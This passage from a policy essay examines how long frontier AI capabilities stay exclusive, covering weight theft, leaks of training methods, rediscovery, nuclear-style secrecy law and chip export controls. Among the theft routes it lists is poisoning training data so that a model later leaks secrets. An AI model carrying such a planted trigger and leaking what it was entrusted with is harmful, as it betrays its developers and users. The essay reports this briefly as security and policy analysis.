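Outside estimates are no more reassuring. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. *After Mythos* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that most of them remain vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. The second estimate is somewhat more pessimistic, since a company truly at SL3 should be able to stop most criminals.

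A developer's claim to meet one of the security levels RAND published in 2024 is hard to verify, because RAND wrote them as a rough guide rather than a standard that anyone can certify. Developers that make such claims are assessing themselves. A separate RAND report examines how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, as possible models for AI.

### Whether a determined state will succeed

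Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think developers can't stop the most capable states from stealing their AI systems, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it wouldn't be worth it. He takes their view seriously because an attacker has to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Iran guarded its enrichment plant at Natanz carefully, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it with the Stuxnet malware, reportedly at a cost of about a billion dollars.

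Heavy security could also erase the lead it is meant to protect. Brundage estimated that the leading companies were only a few months ahead of one another. A company would soon lose its lead if security halved its research speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Requiring security clearances, as weapons laboratories do, would shut out the many foreign citizens American AI companies depend on.

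Brundage replies that much less should be protected. He wouldn't try to keep most algorithmic ideas secret, because an engineer can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two. RAND agrees that such insights are harder to protect than weights, though it doesn't think the task hopeless. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and writing them down at one a second would take about 32,000 years (Brundage's figure of hundreds of thousands is too high). He wants the weights of the few most important models kept in something like a bank vault, with narrow, closely watched channels for questions and answers. He also wants governments to help pay for the research so that no company bears the whole cost.

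He offers two precedents, and neither is very close. The first is nuclear weapons. Nobody has destroyed New York with a stolen warhead, partly because governments have spent billions of dollars guarding their arsenals while keeping the weapons ready for use. But unlike warheads, model weights are often in constant use to answer questions from the public. The second is the private keys that secure internet commerce, some of which would be worth billions to a thief. Keys are far easier to lock away than weights, yet RAND's catalogue of attacks includes a 2023 case in which Chinese spies obtained a Microsoft signing key.

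The engineering argument is stronger because it depends on the size of the weights and on how few people need them. Much of it also depends on confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, but in 2024 RAND thought it might not yet be ready for everyday use on AI chips. Brundage reported in 2025 that it could not yet handle full-sized commercial models.

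Brundage also says a realistic goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That goal is harder to reach than Stuxnet's cost suggests. Stuxnet cost a billion dollars, several times what Gemini Ultra cost to train, but RAND points out that states reuse their hacking tools, so the next operation costs far less than the first. Time also matters to a rival state, which gains little from a theft that takes eleven months if it could train an equivalent model in a year.

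That test suits a country with a large AI industry. It is much less useful for an attacker that could never train such a model, because theft may be its only way to get one before somebody publishes something as good. Criminals and terrorists are in this position, and SL3 is meant to stop them. North Korea is a harder case. By one estimate it spends $400 million to $800 million on its hackers, and it has no AI company near the frontier. It would still need enough chips to run a stolen model, but the lag for such a state depends almost entirely on how well the developer guards the weights.

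## How long training methods, data and engineering skill stay exclusive

A rival that can't steal a model's weights has to train its own model. Chips alone would leave it far from a leading one. It would also need training methods, data, and staff who can keep thousands of chips working together for months, and secrecy protects only some of these.

| What the rival needs | What makes it hard to get |
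|---|---|
| Training methods | Secrecy, for as long as it lasts |
| Public text | Very little, apart from the work of cleaning it |
| Licensed and purpose-made data | Money and contracts |
| Practice tasks for the model | Money, and some secrecy |
| Skill in running a large training job | Experience, because much of the skill is tacit |

### Data

Text from the public web is the easiest ingredient to get. At the end of 2020 a group of volunteers released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and anyone can gather more. Companies mainly hide how they select and clean the text. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), leaves raw datasets out of its definition of an insight but includes new ways of cleaning and selecting data, because these choices can noticeably change how well a model performs.

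Some training text has an owner who can demand payment. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A rival beyond the reach of US courts could get the same books almost free, so copyright makes data expensive only for some developers.

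Developers also pay for practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A maths problem needs only a known answer, but a programming task needs a working copy of the software and tests that the model can't cheat.

These tasks go out of date as models improve. In one common version of the method, the training program compares each score with the average for that task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Pass-or-fail scores vary most on tasks the model passes half the time. The developer therefore has to keep making harder tasks. A thief who copied last year's collection could use it to catch up with last year's model, but would then need new tasks. Rivals can also buy tasks from outside firms that supply more than one developer.

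### Skill in running a large training job

In 2024 Meta described how it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. On average, each chip would cause one stoppage in nearly six years of running. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

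Engineers have to save the model's state often, find the faulty machine among thousands and restart without losing much work. They also have to notice when a run is going badly even though it hasn't stopped, and work out whether the data, the program or the hardware is to blame. Meta has published a good deal about how it handled these problems. A newcomer can read all of it and still be slow to diagnose its own failures, much as the weapon designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied took years to become useful.

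Researchers also have tacit knowledge they call taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a report that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who have much better taste than beginners. The essay leaves open whether researchers at the best company have better taste than those at the second best, the comparison that matters to a close rival.

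A researcher's judgment is hard to steal, but an AI company can get it by hiring the researcher. The Soviet Union could bring a spy home, but it didn't fully trust him once he was there.

### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

A training method can be very expensive to discover but very easy to pass on. For example, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They then used roughly the same amount of computation as the company's earlier model, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, to train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The new model performed better. The rule they found, which is to use about 20 tokens of text for every weight, can be stated in one sentence.

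Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this among their examples of algorithmic insights, which they define as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories, and many employees need it for their work. By the same arithmetic as for weights, if 500 people know a method and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 39 per cent.

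They also find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that an idea like the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which RAND had already identified in its work on weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, steering a friendly conversation towards technical details (elicitation), exploiting former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit some of the 44, such as exposed passwords or a careless former employee.

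The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level assumes the company has also taken the matching measures for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
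| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; limits on foreign travel; staff report relationships |
| ISL5 | Separate shielded buildings; no remote work; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2. The upper levels depend on dividing research into compartments so that no employee knows everything. The study gives an example of how awkward this would be. At ISL5, a researcher who needs a result from another project doesn't know who works on that project. She sends her request through an administrator who isn't cleared for the technical content. Two people on the other project write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on an approved storage device to a handover point.

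A company that worked like this could lose more to slow research than it would have lost to spies. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Only one of the 20 was included for expertise in AI research, so the study is a better guide to how insights leak than to how soon a rival would have found them anyway. Its only estimate is that some advantages last weeks and others may last years.

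### Publication, job moves and rediscovery

Rivals often don't need spies, because companies have published many of their best ideas. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published its rule for balancing the number of weights against the amount of training text in March 2022. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a thief would have gained a lasting advantage by stealing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, before its inventors described it. But they described it in 2017, so the theft would have had to happen more than five years before ChatGPT made the method famous.

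Leading companies have since become more guarded. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company trained it. Withholding such details helps only while every capable competitor does the same, because one company that publishes a method gives it to everybody.

Employees also take methods with them when they change jobs. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, including the GPT-3 paper's lead author, left and helped found Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI had already published the main ideas, but these founders also had the experience of building the model, including knowledge of what doesn't work.

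The law does little to stop employees from taking what they know to another company. California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, won't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law does forbid taking files. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced further charges against a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology firm. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, he uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start his own company. Prosecuting someone for what they remember is much harder, and they may not realise that part of it is secret.

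Keeping out staff who might leave for another country can backfire. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, in 1955 after accusing him of spying but never proving it. He went on to build missiles for China, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are the best recent example of rediscovery. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, but hid the working from users and did not publish its training recipe. In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published their own recipes in the same week. Both used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check.

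OpenAI probably had the idea to itself for more than four months. In November 2023 the press reported a breakthrough in reasoning at the company, and if those reports concerned the same work, the method stayed exclusive for at least fourteen months. The rediscovery wasn't fully independent either. Competitors knew the approach worked because OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning and that its model did better with more time to think, much as other governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy. They also attribute part of DeepSeek's success to distillation from reasoning models.

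Competition makes rediscovery faster. Suppose six rivals are independently looking for a method that would take each of them three years on average to find, and each is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other. The first to find it would take a sixth of that time on average, or six months. Real companies' chances aren't independent, because they read the same papers and hire the same people, but a method that would take any one rival years to find may still be found by one of them much sooner.

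### Ord's estimate of two months to two years

Ord thinks an AI project's key ideas would leak even if the project were as secure as Los Alamos. Judging by the Soviet spying, he guesses that each idea would take roughly two months to two years to leak.

The dates in his history fit this fairly well. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report about two months after British scientists finished it. The Soviets learned about plutonium roughly two years after American chemists isolated it, and nearly three years after the Americans first had the idea.

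Ord concludes from this that research on safety has to proceed alongside research on capability. Some people have suggested that developers first make AI more powerful and work on controlling it just before it reaches general intelligence. That plan works only if the leading developer is far enough ahead to stop and do this work. If rivals get the key ideas within two years, the leader has almost no time to spare.

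Ord bases his range on ideas that spies obtained, so it applies to a rival with excellent spies. Even some of these ideas never reached everyone who wanted them. Germany, for example, never learned of its mistake about graphite. Ord accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual help from communist sympathisers in the West, though he thinks a belief in open technology might motivate leaks in a similar way.

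In most other respects, a company that competes for staff should leak faster than a wartime laboratory. A physicist at Los Alamos couldn't resign and join a competing bomb project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes Los Alamos as a town where scientists lived in government housing and worked in separate groups. RAND's ISL5 would recreate much of this, but AI companies work very differently now. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that private firms have nothing like the government's security clearance system, and that spying on them carries lighter penalties, which makes money a stronger motive.

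Stolen ideas may also be quicker to use in AI than in nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists redid the stolen work before they relied on it. An AI team can test a training trick on a small model within days, although some tricks that work on small models fail on large ones.

A single important idea therefore probably stays exclusive to one of today's companies for less than two years. A complete recipe may stay exclusive for longer than that, because it consists of thousands of decisions that nobody could pass on in a conversation. A recipe is also useful only to someone with the chips, data and staff to follow it, though a thief who lacked them could sell it to someone who had them.

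### Whether spying matters less if progress comes from scale

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that leading American AI research is vulnerable to espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. How much China would gain from such espionage depends on what it could steal.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying is likely to matter more if the scaling hypothesis is false. This hypothesis holds that current techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if developers make the models large enough. If it is true, the leader is ahead because it has more chips and is willing to spend more, and a spy can't steal those advantages. If progress instead depends on a few abstract ideas, which are easy to steal, one theft could erase a long lead. The essay makes an exception for practical knowledge, such as how to process data or assemble enough computing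 power, which would be worth stealing either way.

The evidence since the start of 2025 doesn't clearly favour either view. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power or less, which suggests that ideas matter a great deal. But DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million, so it still needed a lot of chips even though good methods made them go further.

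Reasoning models fall partly on both sides. They depended on a new method, which showed that making older models larger was not the only way to make progress, but developers then improved them by using far more computing power on that method. They also show that an important idea can be of little value to a spy, since someone who stole the recipe when o1 came out would have been four months ahead of anyone who waited for DeepSeek to publish.

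Spies may gain more from small improvements than from famous ideas. Suppose a leading company has found a hundred tricks, each of which gets 1 per cent more out of its chips. A rival without them would need about 2.7 times as many chips to keep up (1.01 to the power of 100), so the tricks would be worth stealing even if progress comes mainly from scale. Nobody would bother to publish most of them, and no employee could explain all hundred in a conversation, but the company's code would contain them all.

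Cheap methods for improving a finished model pose a different kind of risk, because the method may be the only thing a small team lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a team could apply these methods to a model it had downloaded, without paying for a full training run.

### Classifying methods by law

Ordinary classification wouldn't stop AI research methods from spreading, although some lawyers have suggested that the government classify them for this purpose. American officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes methods that a company develops with its own money.

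The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons covers even private citizens and facts assembled from public sources, as the *Progressive* case showed. Zhang and Henderson argue that it may well apply to an AI model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb. If someone could extract nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the weights might be born secret. A closed model's developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. The government could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces, or ask a court to block a release. A developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks might also find it harder to claim it had no reason to expect harm.

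The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule wouldn't cover the methods that companies use to train their models. The Act protects information about nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate energy. A more efficient way to train a language model fits none of these categories, even if someone later uses the model for weapons work. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover training methods.

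Cliffipedia's encyclopedia article *Born secret* explains that in nuclear research, work on some new ways of separating isotopes can stay unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of material. A law on AI could similarly leave a method unrestricted until it produced a dangerous ability. By then, though, researchers would probably have discussed the method widely, and the company might be using it in ordinary products.

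Researchers would also struggle to know what the law allowed. In the early years of the American nuclear programme, scientists often couldn't tell what they were permitted to publish or even discuss. AI researchers would have more trouble, because the same method can improve both a medical assistant and a hacking tool. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also warns that secrecy about how companies build their models could make it harder for outsiders to notice when a model has aims its developers didn't intend.

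The essay quotes a test from Wellerstein, the historian of nuclear secrecy, who thinks secrecy might suit a field if others are unlikely to discover the information independently, if its harmful uses are large compared with its good ones, and if someone can effectively control it. General training methods do badly on all three counts, and an American law would not have stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing in China. A technique that only made models better at designing dangerous viruses might pass if few people elsewhere were working on it.

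## How far computing power plays the part of fissile material

Producing fissile material delayed the Soviet bomb for longer than obtaining the design did. If chips play the same part in AI, governments could slow its spread by withholding them, even after training methods have leaked.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to control than data, methods or finished models. It is hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The owner of a chip can keep other people off it, and a chip busy with one job can't do another, whereas any number of people can copy a file. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type is. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

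In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the records, and would check that discarded chips had been destroyed. The aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will track its own chips too, for the same reason that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

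In the comparison with nuclear weapons, the computing power behind a model corresponds to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, which affects the size of the explosion. Those who make this comparison cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its test scores. But developers were improving their methods in the same years that they were buying more chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. Computing power clearly matters a great deal, but it limits what a developer can do less firmly than the correlation suggests.

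### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, an American company, designs over 90 per cent of the graphics chips used in data centres, according to figures Sastry and colleagues collected. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips for Nvidia. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs, and Samsung had the rest.

The factory coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and etches the pattern into the surface, repeating this for dozens of layers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

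No part of the nuclear supply chain is as concentrated as the supply chain for advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with modest resources, whereas no country has yet built a commercial rival to ASML's EUV machines.

A determined state can partly get around this. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made fairly advanced chips with an older kind of lithography machine, which has to go over the finest layers several times. This is slower and wastes more chips, but a government that cares more about having chips than about their price may accept that.

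### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison with uranium, likening making chips to mining the ore and training a model to enriching it. But they concede that the data, not the chip, is the material being processed. The chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

A chip that has trained one model can train another the next month, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. If chips are like centrifuges, the counterpart of enriched uranium is the file of weights, which anyone can copy. Chip controls are therefore more like the controls on centrifuge parts that Khan's network evaded than like a guard on a stockpile of bomb material.

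Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive, which helps customs officers find them at a border and lets inspectors check what a sample contains. A box of chips gives off no comparable signal. Inspectors can still find a large data centre by its size, heat and electricity use, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they can't tell AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing by electricity use alone.

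The amounts in circulation differ too. Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for weapons-grade uranium, and 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so any missing quantity is alarming. Companies buy advanced chips by the million for ordinary business. If five million are in use and 5,000 disappear, the loss is one in a thousand, which is easy to mistake for breakage or record-keeping errors.

Chip controls benefit from how quickly chips become outdated. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a government that acquired a stock in 1960 still has it. Chips improve so quickly that a smuggled stock falls behind within a few years, and the smuggler has to keep smuggling more. But the same improvement undermines any control with a fixed limit, because the same money buys more computing power each year.

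A developer can also rent chips in another country over the internet, which has no nuclear equivalent. Renting could get around an export ban, but it may be easier to control than a sale, because a cloud company already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and can cut the customer off. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody is trying to deceive it. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to deceive it. A customer can also split the work between several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole job.

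### Export controls and smuggling

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original rule applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with each other very quickly. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that exchanged data more slowly, which the rule didn't cover. The government extended the rule to these versions in October 2023, but DeepSeek had time to obtain the 2,048 chips on which it trained V3. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including EUV machines. Ansari quotes a description of the controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for chips.

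American policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is faster than the H100, to approved customers in China, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. Governments have sold uranium to foreign power stations for decades, but they don't let weapons-grade uranium be sold to a rival in return for a share of the revenue. The decision suggests that the American government doesn't really regard chips as fissile material, even if officials speak as though it does.

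In the same month, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips. The total number of smuggled chips is probably much higher, because officials can count only what they find. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as evidence that chips get past even tight controls.

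Ansari identifies three gaps in the controls: officials can't verify who is using a chip after its sale, can't reliably detect shipments that pass through a third country, and can't stop a restricted company from renting chips or combining many weaker ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more inspectors, which would help with the first two, and also want the chips themselves to enforce the rules. For example, a chip could answer requests from computers at known locations, signing each reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the request must come from within 150 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer without copying the key.

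A chip could also require a licence that must be renewed periodically, or authorisation to run in a large group. Hendrycks and colleagues think existing security features make much of this possible through software updates, though they accept that it would reduce smuggling but not end it. Ansari is more cautious about hardware that counts a chip's operations and stops the chip at a limit. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them to find faults, not to resist a hostile owner. A secure version would take eighteen months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

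### Why the requirement for computing power keeps falling

The amount of fissile material that a bomb needs has barely changed. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has said that 4 kilograms can be enough. Designers can reduce the amount by compressing the metal harder or surrounding it with a better reflector, but physics allows little further reduction.

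By contrast, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as methods and data improve. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. That is a very large run, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest had probably passed 10²⁶. The table shows the requirement two years later, using the 2024 assumptions of Sastry and colleagues for the H100, which come to about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a rent of $5.60 an hour. The last column shows how long the training would take on 5,000 H100s, about as many chips as the Justice Department's case involved.

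| Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Rent | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | $2.6 billion | 10½ years |
| Threefold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | $290 million | 14 months |
| Sixfold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | $72 million | 3½ months |
| Twentyfold | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | $6.5 million | 10 days |

A smuggled batch of chips that is nearly useless for this purpose today could therefore be enough in two years, even if nobody smuggles more. In contrast, a country that had a tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb in 1950 still had about a tenth ten years later, unless it made more.

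The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading developers' training compute is also growing, by about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations now will use 1.25 × 10²⁸ in two years. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls can't stop a rival from reaching today's level, but can keep it behind the best models for as long as larger training runs keep producing better models.

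Whether preserving a lead is enough depends on the danger. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons are all-or-nothing, since even an old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. If the concern is which country has the stronger economy or army, staying ahead may be enough. But a model that could guide a novice through making a virus would be as dangerous in a terrorist's hands in 2030 as in 2026, even if much better models existed by then, unless defences had improved. For that kind of capability, AI is more like the bomb than AI Frontiers suggests, and a control that only preserves a lead helps much less.

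### How fast it falls

The best estimates of this rate disagree widely. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that a model's ability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its methods and data:

ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability extra computing power adds, and *b* stands for everything else. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way, and the estimate of how quickly *b* was rising comes from the best models. Dividing the yearly rise in *b* (0.297) by *k* (0.168) gives about 1.77, so the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *e* to the power of 1.77, or about six, each year.

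The result is very sensitive to *k*. One family of Meta's models gives a fall of about fourfold a year, another gives about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. A second calculation, based on the most efficient models of each period rather than the most capable, gives about ninefold, with a range of three to forty. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which makes sense for studying how the leaders improve. But followers can use distillation, so the estimate may understate how quickly the requirement falls for them.

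MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how fast the compute needed to catch up has fallen. MIRI is a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so it has a stake in how long chip controls could work. For each of a series of test scores, the post plots the least compute that had been enough to reach it by each date. The requirement fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. The older estimate, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, was about threefold a year.

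MIRI's figure is uncertain because some of its trend lines rest on only two or three models. Estimates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* first attributed the result to two unusually inefficient models, but withdrew that objection after the author removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Other objections were harder to answer, including that newer models may have had more practice on the tests and that reasoning models need less training partly because they do more work each time they answer. The post settles on about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. The critic also thought threefold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

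Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. Including their margins of error, the estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Anyone planning a chip control should probably assume that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, and prepare for tenfold or more. The meters that Ansari describes would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Even at threefold a year, the compute needed for today's capabilities would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600 in that time.

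Epoch AI suspects that much of the savings in compute comes from better data, including text generated by other models. It cites an early case in which distillation preserved 97 per cent of a model's ability for about 3 per cent of the compute. If that is typical, a lagging developer can use a leading model's answers in place of many of the chips it lacks, so chip controls need to be accompanied by controls on how freely outsiders can copy those answers.

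The other suggestion is more favorable to chip controls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, and that both help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the newer design was about 6 times as efficient as the older one in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times as large. If so, a group with few chips would gain much less from new methods than a large company does. However, the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, and the paper extrapolates from them by a factor of about 100,000.

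*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose such a card performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ in a year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the card could train in a year what takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today after about eleven and a half years of such progress. At sixfold a year this would take seven years, and at twentyfold little more than four. These dates are probably too early, because a large model wouldn't fit in the card's memory and some of the savings depend on large training runs. But a few hundred cards in a warehouse might be enough long before then, and satellite photographs wouldn't reveal them.

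Some dangerous models may need little computing power even now. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 5,000 chips in the table could train it in less than a day. A 2023 American executive order therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

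### What a thief needs to run stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights skips the training but still needs chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and they therefore want strong security for weights alongside any control on chips.

How much a thief can do still depends on how many chips he has. The 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example fits in the memory of 16 H100s. At two operations per weight, each token takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations, so 16 chips could produce up to 6,000 tokens a second, or about half a million thousand-token answers a day. The real figure could be several times lower, because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Even so, it would be plenty for a criminal gang writing malware or a terrorist with questions about a virus. No export control can stop a determined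 group from getting 16 chips, which would cost about half a million dollars.

A thief with a data centre of 50,000 such chips could run the model about 3,000 times as much as a thief with two servers. A government could use that capacity for research, for attacking thousands of networks at once, or for training the stolen model further. Chip controls can make a real difference at this scale, because that many chips require a building, a power supply and a long series of purchases. Reasoning models increase the advantage of having more chips, since they give better answers when they do more computing on each one. The same stolen file is therefore worth less to someone with two servers than to the company that trained it.

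### Whether AI has an excludable input

A June 2025 article in AI Frontiers argues that a nuclear-style regime is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but some are smuggled, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the need for them. Controls also give customers a reason to look for substitutes. Sastry and colleagues make this last point too, and add that China could end up with a separate supply chain that the United States could not influence.

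The article is right about chips but exaggerates when it says that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in a few places. Groves's attempt to corner the market in uranium ore could only have worked for a while, and centrifuges later made enrichment easier. Governments could never completely stop a determined state from obtaining the material, but they still found it worthwhile to make obtaining it slower and more expensive.

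AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give the country imposing them "a window of time before competitors catch up", but objects to the idea that they can shut a rival out for good. Sastry and colleagues don't make that claim. They think controls on computing power may influence when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it does. They want governments to prepare defences in the meantime, partly by using the most powerful computers to develop protection against models that others will later train on ordinary ones.

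Both sides therefore agree that chip controls are temporary, and they disagree mainly about whether a temporary control should be modelled on nuclear policy. A ban can delay a rival by years if the rival needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has no factory to make them. China is building such factories, and Klyman and Piliero put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. Chip controls look more promising against countries and groups with neither factories nor large data centres, provided nobody gives or sells them a finished model.

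## How capability spreads through public access and published weights

Withholding chips from a country achieves little if the country can copy or download a model that someone else has trained. Some developers sell access to closed models, which gives outsiders a chance to copy them, and others publish their weights, which outsiders can download.

Developers of closed AI models sell the public access to them while keeping the weights on their own servers. Outsiders can query a closed model at any time and study its behaviour in as much detail as they can pay for. Nuclear powers have never sold the public comparable access to their weapons. The nearest equivalent is collecting radioactive debris that drifts away from another country's test, which is how the United States found out about the Soviet test of 1949. Debris reveals only a few facts about a bomb, and it is available only after a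 detonation.

### What passes through a model's answers

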